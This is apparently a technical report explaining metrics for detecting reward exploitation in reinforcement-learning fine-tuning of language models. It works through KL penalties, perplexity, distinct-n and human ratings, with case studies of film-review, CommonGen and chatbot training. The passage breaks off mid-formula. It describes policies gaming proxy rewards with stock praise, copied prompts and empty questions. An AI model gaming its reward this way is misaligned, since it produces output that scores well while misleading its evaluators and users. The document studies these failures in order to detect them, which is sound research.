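# Measuring degenerate reward exploitation in text generation experiments

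## What the five metrics measure and how they are computed

Developers often finish training a language model with a stage in which the model writes text, a program scores the text, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The scoring is automatic because people cannot read every output. Some text scores well and is bad all the same. Take a program that estimates how positive a film review is. "Wonderful, wonderful, a wonderful, wonderful film" could score near the top of its scale, and a reader would learn nothing about the film from it. Real cases look much the same. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the scorer attaches high scores to them, and models that write long, confident answers which score well without being more helpful. (A token is the word or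 piece of a word that a model writes at each step.)

The *policy* is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Training starts from a *reference model*, and experimenters keep a frozen copy of it for comparison. The *proxy reward* is an automatic score that stands in for the quality people want. *Degenerate reward exploitation* means raising the proxy reward through text that is repetitive, generic, empty, incoherent or wrong.

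A related term, *over-optimisation*, refers to further training that raises the proxy reward while true quality falls. Lambert separates it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong target, so scoring fresh prompts with the same reward may not reveal the problem. Experimenters therefore look at perplexity under the reference model, the diversity of the text, divergence from the reference model, rewards not used in training, and human ratings.

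### The constrained objective and its optimum

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to a complete output $x$, $\pi_0(x)$ is the reference model's probability, and $r(x)$ is the proxy reward, with the prompt left out of the notation. Training on reward alone maximises the average of $r(x)$ over the policy's outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the exact solution is a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a flawless reward, since any probability on a second-best output lowers the average, so collapse onto one output is a separate fault from a badly chosen reward. Korbak and colleagues concede that one might want only the best output in translation or summarisation, but they argue that the spread of a distribution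 is still useful there as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

The usual remedy is a penalty on divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\,[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose formula comes below, and $\beta$ sets how much reward has to accompany each unit of divergence. (On a plot of reward against divergence it appears as a slope, and so as a price.) The policy that maximises this objective is the reference distribution, reweighted:

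$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, \exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation, which Lambert sets out, is short. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)) - r(x)/\beta$. Folding the reward term into the logarithm gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*) - \log Z$. The policy has no influence on $Z$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

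If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ produces the higher-scoring output about 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero the policy collapses as if there were no penalty. The formula also shows that the penalty gives very little protection against bad text that scores well and is already likely under the reference model.

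Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method, applies the constraint to text that the policy has just written. For each output, the training program computes the reward and the log-probability under both the policy and the frozen reference model. It then updates the policy on the combined score $r(x) - \beta(\log \pi(x) - \log \pi_0(x))$, whose average is the objective above. Lambert calls this kind of penalty the most popular form of constraint as of 2026. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset and score no new text during training, so they build the constraint into the loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and raises $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Other offline methods penalise outputs that the dataset does not support. These offline losses don't measure how far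 the policy's own text has drifted from the reference model, so an experimenter must sample from the policy and compute the divergence separately.

### Perplexity, one name for two quantities

For an output of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the perplexity under the reference model is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the reference model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one in thirty. Gibberish gets a high value, so experimenters use perplexity to check fluency. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) cites a grammar correction score, based on GPT-2 perplexity, that reportedly tracks human ratings better than older measures that compare outputs with human-written answers. Grammar correction is a favorable case, though, because the outputs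 start out close to sensible sentences.

Papers also use "perplexity" for the policy's own perplexity on human text. The formula is the same, but the tokens come from human writing and the probabilities come from the policy. It measures how well the policy can still predict human writing, and it can move in the opposite direction from the perplexity of the policy's text under the reference model. For example, a policy that always writes one plausible sentence produces text with low perplexity under the reference model, but it has very high perplexity on human text because it gives almost no probability to any other sentence.

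A table headed "perplexity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what text was scored and which model supplied the probabilities. In another variant, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) trains policies from Mistral 7B and scores the readability of their text with GPT-2, which is neither the policy nor its starting point.

### Distinct-n and entropy

Distinct-n is the number of different n-token sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-token sequences. The measure comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), which divided by the number of generated tokens instead. This makes little difference except in very short texts. The paper's baseline chatbot on film subtitles had a distinct-2 of 0.0136, and four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its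 replies.

Distinct-1 can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed within each output or across all of them. If a policy answers every prompt with the same sentence of ten different words, distinct-1 is 1.0 within each output, but across 1,000 outputs it is 10 distinct words divided by 10,000 total words, or 0.001. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, observe that earlier work had mostly looked for repetition within single outputs. They therefore add Self-BLEU, which measures how much each output overlaps with all the others. A higher score means less diversity.

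Length distorts the measure too, because longer texts reuse more words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, divide the number of distinct tokens by the number one would expect from random draws:

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here $U$ counts the distinct tokens, $C$ counts all tokens and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the adjusted score as independent of length, which seems too strong for single outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number of distinct tokens in a 100-token text is 99.9, so the adjusted score is almost the same as the unadjusted one. The correction starts to matter when one pools many outputs. For 100,000 tokens, the expected number is about 43,000.

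All of these scores measure only wording, and two replies that share no words can mean the same thing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) therefore pairs the adjusted score with a semantic one, which converts each output into a vector that represents its meaning and takes one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Higher diversity also doesn't necessarily mean higher quality. In the 2015 chatbot study, human judges preferred the proposed method to an older translation-based system, even though the older system had a higher distinct-2 on Twitter conversations (0.351 against 0.270).

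Entropy measures spread from the policy's probabilities instead of its words:

$$H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\,[\log \pi(x)]$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always writes the same text has an entropy of zero, and one that chooses evenly among $K$ texts has an entropy of $\log K$. An experimenter estimates entropy by sampling outputs and averaging $-\log \pi(x)$.

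### KL divergence and its estimate from samples

The divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over the policy's own outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\,[\log \pi(x) - \log \pi_0(x)]$$

Summing over all possible texts to get the exact divergence is infeasible, so Lambert's procedure estimates it from samples. The policy generates a sample, both models compute the log-probability of each token, and the difference between their totals is the value for that sample. The average over $N$ samples is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, though the value for a single sample can be negative and the true divergence cannot.

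The divergence is not symmetric. Because it is computed on samples from the policy, it is large when the policy often produces text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Some papers report it in nats per token and others in nats per sequence. For a 200-token answer, 0.1 nats per token is 20 nats per sequence. This report uses nats per sequence.

### How perplexity, entropy and KL fit together

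For outputs of fixed length $T$ the three quantities obey an identity. The average of $\log \pi(x)$ is $-H(\pi)$ by definition. The average of $-\log \pi_0(x)$ is $T$ times the logarithm of the perplexity, if one averages the log-probabilities over all outputs before taking the exponential. Substituting both into the formula for KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) = T \log \mathrm{PPL} - H(\pi)$$

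(For outputs of varying length the identity holds with the average length in place of $T$, provided the perplexity pools all tokens. It fails when a third model computes the perplexity, as in Pathmanathan and Huang's readability score.)

In this example, all outputs are ten tokens long and the reference model's own text has a perplexity of 30. The model's KL from itself is zero, so its entropy is $10 \log 30$, or 34.0 nats. We compare it with three invented policies.

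| Policy | Perplexity under reference | Entropy (nats) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model itself | 30 | 34.0 | 0 |
| Always one sentence, reference probability 0.5 per token | 2 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Always one gibberish string, reference probability 0.0001 per token | 10,000 | 0 | 92.1 |
| Varied text, somewhat narrower than the reference | 30 | 27.1 | 6.9 |

Perplexity identifies the gibberish, but anyone who reads lower as better would rank the policy with one stock sentence above the reference model. KL increases for both failures, though much more for the gibberish. At $\beta = 0.1$ the KL penalty is 9.2 units of reward for the gibberish and 0.69 for the stock sentence, so a reward that favours the stock sentence even moderately can outweigh the penalty. KL by itself also doesn't distinguish the stock sentence from the varied policy in the last row, whose entropy corresponds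 to an even choice among more than 500 billion outputs. As Khalifa and colleagues note, a policy concentrated on a few outputs typically shows a high divergence, but the amount depends on how probable those outputs are under the reference model, and for bland sentences it can be quite low.

### Why repeated text gets low perplexity

The stock sentence in the table had a high reference probability by assumption, and repetitive text tends to get one in practice too. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* with GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters. They had it generate 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document, and changed only the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and looks for one with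 a high total probability. Pure sampling draws from the model's full distribution, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, 95% here. A passage counts as repetitive if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 |
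| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36 |

No reward training took place here, but greedy decoding and beam search are similar to it because they favor text that scores well on a proxy, in this case the model's own probability. The resulting text has about one-eighth the perplexity of human writing and is far more repetitive. With 64 or more candidates, beam search produced no text.

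The mechanism is a feedback loop in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever the length, and even for phrases sampled at random. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports the same for whole sentences. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of repetition in over 90% of cases, and the effect grew with every further copy. Perplexity averages over tokens, so many high-probability copies outweigh the low-probability first occurrence. If the model gives each token of a 20-token phrase a probability of 0.05 the first time and 0.95 in the next 180 tokens of copies, the whole passage has a perplexity of 1.4.

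Human writing rarely contains several high-probability tokens in a row. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is intrinsic to language, because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a larger model would not eliminate repetition loops. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the loops to repetitions in the training data, and reduced the loops considerably by dropping attention to repeated words during training. Under either explanation, the target for perplexity is still the value for human text, as Holtzman and colleagues advise, and a value far below it is a warning just as one far above it is.

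### Held-out reward and human ratings

Perplexity, diversity and KL can all look healthy while the text is false or unhelpful. A held-out reward addresses quality more directly. It is the average $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r'(x_i)$ over $N$ sampled outputs, where $r'$ scores the same quality as the proxy but took no part in training. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues from 2022 that split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. The policy trained against one of them, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains there stopped carrying over to the other. (In some experiments a stronger "gold" model plays the part of the truth.)

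Comparing the two averages takes some care because a reward model's zero point is usually arbitrary. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, and their training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A safer statistic is the share of prompts on which the policy's output beats the reference model's output under $r'$. Rescaling also can't remove biases that the two reward models share. If they were trained on halves of one dataset whose raters preferred long answers, both will probably give long answers higher scores.

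That leaves asking people. Raters either score single outputs on a scale or choose between two, in which case the result is a win rate, commonly with ties counted as half. What the experimenters tell the raters shapes the answer: the 2015 chatbot study asked its judges to prefer specific replies to generic ones, which made stock phrases lose. The ratings also need a figure for agreement, since raters who disagree at random would put any two systems level. Raw agreement $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters coincide, and Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

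$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Korbak and colleagues collect raw agreement rates from well-known training projects. Raters agreed with one another 68% of the time in one project and 72% in another, and with the researchers 77% of the time in one and 63% in another. If both options in a pair are chosen equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and the four rates correspond to kappas of 0.36, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.26. This agreement is modest, even though researchers usually rely on human ratings when the other metrics disagree.

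A human rater who sees one output at a time cannot know that the policy writes the same thing for everybody. Holtzman and colleagues therefore tested whether a classifier could tell machine text from human text using 20 human ratings per passage and the model's probability for that passage. On the resulting score, where higher is better, nucleus sampling got 0.97, and a common low-diversity setting, which samples from the 40 most probable tokens at reduced randomness, got 0.08. Applied directly, the method gave scores near zero to every sampling method that cuts off improbable tokens, including nucleus sampling, although the raters favoured those methods. Holtzman and colleagues therefore had to blend a little of the model's full distribution back in before computing the score.

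## Film-review continuations trained on a sentiment classifier

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The task is part of GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks that they released with RL4LMs, a code library for training language models on rewards. They reported reward, perplexity, diversity and human ratings for the same kinds of run, so readers can compare the metrics directly. The model has 117 million parameters, which was small even in 2022. Its scores mean little for current models, but the way the metrics agree and disagree is still instructive.

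Each prompt is the opening of a review from the film site IMDB, at most 64 tokens long, and the policy writes the next 48 tokens. The continuation should be positive even when the opening is negative. The proxy reward comes from a classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact text-analysis model, and trained on labelled reviews to score how positive a text is. Training runs for 64,000 steps, with an update every 1,280. If a step is one token, as in the paper's formal description of the task, training covers only about 1,300 continuations.

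The coefficient $\beta$ on the KL penalty is not fixed. The experimenter chooses a target divergence, and the program adjusts $\beta$ to hold the policy near it:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.2\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)$$

When the policy's divergence exceeds the target, $\beta$ rises and the penalty on divergence increases. The clipping limits each change to 4%, so over 50 updates $\beta$ can grow about sevenfold from its starting value of 0.1, or shrink to about 0.013. Ramamurthy and colleagues ran PPO with targets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, and also without a penalty. The formula is per token, so the targets come to roughly 1, 2.4 and 4.8 nats for a 48-token sequence.

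### What the automatic metrics registered

The figures below are averages over five random seeds on the validation reviews. The supervised model learned only by imitating positive human reviews, without a reward.

| Policy | Classifier score | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 | 0.312 |
| PPO, KL target 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
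| PPO, KL target 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| PPO, KL target 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

Without the penalty, the policy learned to write praise regardless of the prompt. Ramamurthy and colleagues give "I highly recommend this movie to all!" and "worth watching" as typical phrases. In one sample, the opening describes a thriller about a missing wife, and the policy turns it into a Christmas film with "a wonderful soundtrack and wonderful characters". In another, the policy continues a sober review of Ingmar Bergman's *Shame* with a string of star ratings, each followed by the same recommendation.

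This showed up in both perplexity and distinct-2. The distinct-2 score must pool all the outputs, since the matching distinct-1 score of 0.042 for untrained GPT-2 is too low for a single 48-token text. The number of word pairs that occur exactly once in the whole set fell from about 47,600 to 31,200.

The constrained runs also produce stock praise. One continuation about Al Pacino, from a constrained run of NLPO (a variant of PPO described below), contains "A must see" and "Highly recommend" twice each. The penalty does little against such phrases because they are also likely endings for a film review under the reference model.

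The 30% rise in perplexity is hard to interpret, because repeated stock phrases normally have low perplexity under the reference model. The column label, "Perplexity (GPT-2)", could mean either the reference model's perplexity on the generated texts or the policy's own perplexity on human reviews. The code library, Allen Institute for AI's *RL4LMs*, can compute both, since its documentation describes metrics that take the generated texts, the human texts and the current model as input. The second reading would explain the rise, because the policy has narrowed to praise. It would also explain why untrained GPT-2 starts at 32.2, which is high for text sampled from the 50 most probable tokens and scored by the same model. But supervised training on human reviews should then have lowered the figure, and it rose to 35.5. Neither reading fits all the results, so anyone who wants to reuse the alarm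 would first have to establish which quantity the column reports.

Two of the five kinds of measurement are missing from the table. It gives the target KL divergences but not the divergence each policy reached, so it supports only a rough estimate of how much each nat raised the classifier score. Raising the target from about 1 nat to 2.4 increased the score by 0.048, and doubling the target again increased it by 0.008. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.01 to 0.02, so the second gain could be noise. It's also possible that $\beta$ fell too slowly for the policy to use the additional divergence the higher target allowed, in which case the two policies would have ended at similar divergences.

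The table has no held-out reward either, because the same classifier trained the policies and scored them. A separate experiment on data budgets comes closer to a held-out test. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a second reward classifier on 2,000 labelled reviews instead of the full 20,000, used it to train a policy with PPO, and scored that policy with the full classifier. It reached 0.598, against 0.605 for a policy trained directly on the full classifier, so the gains carried over almost completely. However, both classifiers learned from the same kind of data, and both policies had the modest scores typical of constrained training, so it is unclear whether the unconstrained policy's much larger gain would also have carried over to a second classifier.

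### Human ratings and the cost of the constraint

For the human study, Ramamurthy and colleagues drew 100 continuations per model from the test set and had three crowdworkers rate each one for coherence and sentiment. Higher ratings mean more coherent or more positive text. They do not say which KL target the constrained model in this study used, though the paper's headline results use 0.1.

| Source of text | Coherence | Rated sentiment |
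|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.13 | 3.01 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 3.60 | 3.10 |
| Supervised | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 3.16 | 4.36 |

The raters agreed with the classifier that the unconstrained text was much more positive, so the policy was not exploiting classifier errors. The problem was that the reward measured only sentiment, which was half of the task. It did not reward continuations for following from the opening, and the policy stopped producing ones that did. A better sentiment classifier would not have helped, and neither would a held-out reward that also measured only sentiment.

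The constraint lowered the classifier score by 0.236 points, from 0.838 to 0.602. The unconstrained policy gained 0.349 over untrained GPT-2 and the constrained one gained 0.113, so the constraint removed about two-thirds of the gain. Raters scored the constrained policy 0.78 points lower on sentiment but 0.30 points higher on coherence (p = 0.035). For comparison, human reviewers scored 0.53 points higher than untrained GPT-2 on coherence.

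Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how one weighs positive tone against coherence. The comparison with untrained GPT-2 is clearer. The constrained policy gained 0.48 points in rated sentiment and lost 0.14 points in coherence, a loss that was not statistically significant (p = 0.776). The unconstrained policy lost 0.44 points in coherence, which was significant (p = 0.001).

These ratings are noisy. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For coherence it was 0.124 with the penalty and 0.17 without it, and for sentiment it was 0.116 and 0.196. A single rating is therefore very weak evidence about a single continuation. An average over 300 ratings can still separate two models, because much of the noise cancels, but the 300 ratings cover only 100 texts. If the significance test treated them as independent,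 it overstated the certainty of the difference. Some entries in the published table of p-values also look wrong. A coherence difference of 0.06 between two models has a p-value of 0.001, while the difference of 0.14 above has one of 0.776, although each model had the same number of ratings. Most of the odd entries involve models that combined supervised training with reward training. The coherence p-values used here at least fall steadily as the differences grow.

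A repeat of the comparison with a different algorithm gives some reason to trust the result despite this. Ramamurthy and colleagues used their own natural language policy optimisation (NLPO) and found a coherence gap of 0.33 (p = 0.013). NLPO is PPO with the policy restricted during training to tokens that are more probable under a slightly older copy of itself. Without the KL penalty, NLPO exploited the classifier just as much as PPO did, with a score of 0.858, a perplexity of 41.4 and a distinct-2 of 0.201. The restriction presumably fails because the older copy is updated every few iterations and drifts along with the policy, whereas the reference model in the KL penalty stays fixed.

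Supervised training before PPO did not help either. When Ramamurthy and colleagues started PPO from the supervised model and removed the penalty, the score rose to 0.796 and perplexity to 42.9.

### Where perplexity and diversity disagree

In the runs so far, perplexity and distinct-2 moved together. They came apart when Ramamurthy and colleagues varied the discount factor, a setting that determines how PPO shares out the reward among tokens. The classifier scores a continuation only once it is finished. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a token that stands $k$ steps before the end is credited with the score times $\gamma^k$. At 0.95 the first of 48 tokens gets about 9% of the score, and at 1 every token gets all of it. (The paper's text gives 0.95 as the standard setting, while its list of hyperparameters has 0.99.)

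| Policy | Classifier score | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discount 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 | 0.304 |
| PPO, discount 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 | 0.287 |
| PPO, discount 1 | 0.651 | 41.0 | 0.295 |
| NLPO, discount 0.5 | 0.490 | 37.3 | 0.312 |
| NLPO, discount 0.95 | 0.637 | 32.7 | 0.288 |
| NLPO, discount 1 | 0.624 | 43.7 | 0.300 |

With a discount factor of 1, PPO's perplexity is about as high as in the run without a KL penalty. Its distinct-2 is 0.295, almost the same as untrained GPT-2's 0.294, so monitoring diversity alone would not have revealed the problem. Ramamurthy and colleagues call this run reward hacking, their term for exploiting the reward, and add that most work on training language models with rewards uses a discount factor of 1.

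"Reward hacking" may be too strong a term here. The classifier score rose by only 0.046 over the standard setting, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, and the human study did not include this policy. Perplexity is the only evidence that its text was bad. With NLPO, a discount factor of 0.5 raised perplexity to 37.3 while the classifier score stayed at its starting value. That training did some damage without increasing the reward, so it was not exploitation. High perplexity shows that a policy has changed in some unwelcome way, but the reward curve is also needed to tell whether the reward was the cause.

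A perplexity threshold of 38, or 18% above the untrained model, seems reasonable for separating the good runs from the bad ones. Any threshold between 37.3 and 41.0 would sort the averages correctly, since the highest average among the good runs is 37.3, and the unconstrained runs and the two runs with a discount factor of 1 all average 41.0 or more. Single runs would be harder to sort, because the runs averaging 37.3 have a standard deviation of 5.1 between seeds, and some of them probably exceeded 38. A threshold 10% above the untrained model, or 35.4, would have caught every unconstrained run, but also the supervised model at 35.5, whose text the raters found about as coherent as that of constrained PPO (3.51 against 3.46, p = 0.9).

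Distinct-2 has no comparable threshold. The unconstrained runs range from 0.197 to 0.265, with the highest value for NLPO started from the supervised model, and the lowest constrained run scores 0.274. A cut-off of 0.27 would narrowly separate the two groups, but it would miss both runs with a discount factor of 1. Someone choosing a threshold before training would also not have had these results.

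### Copying the input when the reference model is poor

The project page for the Allen Institute for AI's benchmark, *GRUE (General Reinforced-Language Understanding Evaluation)*, says the KL constraint matters because it prevents reward hacking. The film reviews partly support this, since the constraint reduced the stock praise but did not eliminate it. On two other GRUE tasks, the constraint did not prevent exploitation and may have encouraged it.

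In CommonGen, the model gets a few words, such as "apron cut hat kitchen sausage", and has to write a sensible sentence that uses all of them. The policy is T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, and the rewards measure how closely its sentence resembles sentences that people wrote for the same words. Untrained T5 can't do this task and mostly repeats the prompt, which may earn some reward because the human sentences contain those words too.

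In early runs, PPO and NLPO learned to repeat the given words. Ramamurthy and colleagues then subtracted a point from the reward whenever word sequences from the prompt reappeared in the output, but the policies still exploited the reward. One NLPO output for the words above is "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat".

Their explanation is that the KL penalty deters nonsense only if the reference model gives it low probability. Untrained T5 gives high probability to copies of the prompt and low probability to proper sentences, so the penalty is larger for good answers than for copies. The problem went away when Ramamurthy and colleagues first trained T5 on human sentences and used the result as both the starting point and the reference model.

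| CommonGen policy | Words covered (%) | Rated coherence | Rated common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5 | 91.1 | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| PPO from untrained T5 | 69.3 to 88.5 | 2.84 | 3.03 |
| NLPO from untrained T5 | 49.2 to 82.0 | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Supervised | 94.5 | 4.39 | 4.21 |
| PPO from the supervised model | 96.1 to 97.7 | 4.14 | 4.03 |

(The ranges cover six different reward functions.)

The share of required words that appear in the output, one of the task's official metrics, does not detect copying, since untrained T5 scores 91% on it by copying its prompt. KL divergence would do no better, because a policy that copies its prompt stays close to a reference model that does the same. Pooled distinct-n is also a poor guide, since different prompts yield different copies. Human raters did notice the problem, and gave the NLPO policy less than half the coherence score of the supervised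 model.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Supervised training changed both the reference model and the starting point, and a policy that starts out copying might continue to do so even without a penalty. The runs from untrained T5 also used lax settings, with an initial $\beta$ of 0.001 and a KL target of 2.0, twenty times the loosest target in the film-review runs. A cleaner test would start from the supervised model and penalise divergence from untrained T5. If the policy then drifted back towards copying, the penalty would be the cause.

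Ramamurthy and colleagues report the same copying in ToTTo, a task in which the model describes highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table in a sentence. Policies trained directly from T5 repeated portions of the table. The paper describes ToTTo, along with CommonGen, as especially prone to reward hacking, but its summary table has "no" for ToTTo in the column on whether the task is easily hackable.

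### Exploitation that only the raters may have caught

The last row of the CommonGen table shows a subtler case. PPO from the supervised model, with METEOR (a measure of word overlap with human sentences) as the reward, beat the supervised model on almost every official automatic score, including those it had not trained on. Word coverage rose from 94.5% to 97.7%, and only SPICE, which compares the meaning of sentences, fell slightly, from 0.299 to 0.295. But the raters preferred the supervised model's sentences, by 0.25 points for coherence (p = 0.050) and 0.19 for common sense (p = 0.045).

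On two of the five tasks, including CommonGen, human ratings contradicted the automatic scores in this way. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that the raters may have caught reward hacking that the automatic metrics missed. In one sample that shows how this could happen, the supervised model wrote a sensible sentence about the apron and the sausage but left out the hat. The PPO policy included the hat, but wrote "A man cutting sausage from a hat on an apron in the kitchen".

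However, the study's design accounts for some of the disagreement. The raters did not see the list of required words, so they could not give credit for including the hat and could only notice that the sentence was odd. Agreement among the raters was again low for this policy, with an alpha of 0.073 for coherence and 0.137 for common sense, so two p-values near 0.05 are fairly weak evidence of exploitation.

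## Chatbots trained offline on signs of user approval

Training a chatbot to please its users requires a person to react to every reply, whereas a classifier can score a film-review continuation as soon as the policy writes it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, calls this kind of training "exceedingly tedious" because the policy writes mostly nonsense at first. Users might also teach the chatbot abusive language. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) therefore collected conversations first and then trained on the fixed set in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. The group had tried the method a year earlier in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), with less data and somewhat different rewards.

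### The conversations and the reward

The group put dozens of dialogue models online and let people chat with them. The reference model in the 2020 study is a recurrent network with 76.6 million parameters that was trained on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations. It has a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and writes at most 30 tokens per reply. The 2019 study used 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply for training. The 2020 study used 45,179, after the group removed profanity, invalid inputs and one-character responses.

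Users could upvote or downvote individual replies but seldom did, so Jaques and colleagues computed rewards from the text of the conversations. They tried about 30 candidate rewards and kept eight that tended to be higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Two measure the sentiment of the user's response and any laughter in it, such as "lol" (weight 0.10 each). Two more measure how similar the chatbot's reply is to the user's message (0.15 each). The other four depend only on the chatbot's text, and they reward positive sentiment and questions (0.10 each) and penalize repeating words within a reply or across the conversation (0.15 each).

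The 2019 version also rewarded long conversations. In a conversation of $N$ utterances, utterance $n$ earned $\gamma^{N-n}N$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5, the last of ten utterances earns 10 and the seventh earns 1.25. Jaques and colleagues dropped this reward in 2020, when they found that it was no higher for upvoted replies.

A policy can earn the question reward without any help from the user. It gets half a point for a question word such as "where" and half a point for a question mark, whether or not the question makes sense.

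### Why unseen replies look valuable

Q-learning trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted future reward from writing token $a$ after the conversation so far, $s$, and choosing well from then on. For each token in the dataset, training moves the estimate towards a target:

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Here $r_t$ is the observed reward and $s_{t+1}$ is the conversation with the new token added. The maximum ranges over all 20,000 tokens, but the dataset usually shows what happened after only one of them. The network has to extrapolate for the others. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and warn that such estimates can be arbitrarily bad.

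Taking the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to select ones that are too high. Suppose every token is worth zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 20,000 estimates is then about 4 on average, compared with 1.4 in a game with eight possible moves. The inflated value enters the target for the preceding token, so the network also learns to overvalue the tokens that lead up to an unseen reply. Online training would eventually correct the estimate, because the policy would write that reply and receive a low reward, but offline training never tests the reply.

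Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot. Two agents learned from the same stream of experience with the same algorithm, but only one controlled the robot, and the other did much worse in every trial. More data may not help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on recordings of an expert. The agent's value estimates were large and positive while its actual returns were negative, and extra samples did not close the gap. The paper also shows that if each update adds an error of at most $\delta$, the total error can reach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ at a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 but only $2\delta$ at the 0.5 that Jaques and colleagues used. The low discount factor therefore limits how much error accumulates, but it does not reduce $\delta$ for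 tokens missing from the dataset.

### How KL-control uses the reference model

KL-control is the name Jaques and colleagues give to a penalty on divergence from the reference model. Their objective is $\mathbb{E}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$, which is the constrained objective of the first section divided by $c$, so $c$ plays the part of $\beta$. They set it to 2. At each token the policy collects

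$$\frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{c} + \log \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

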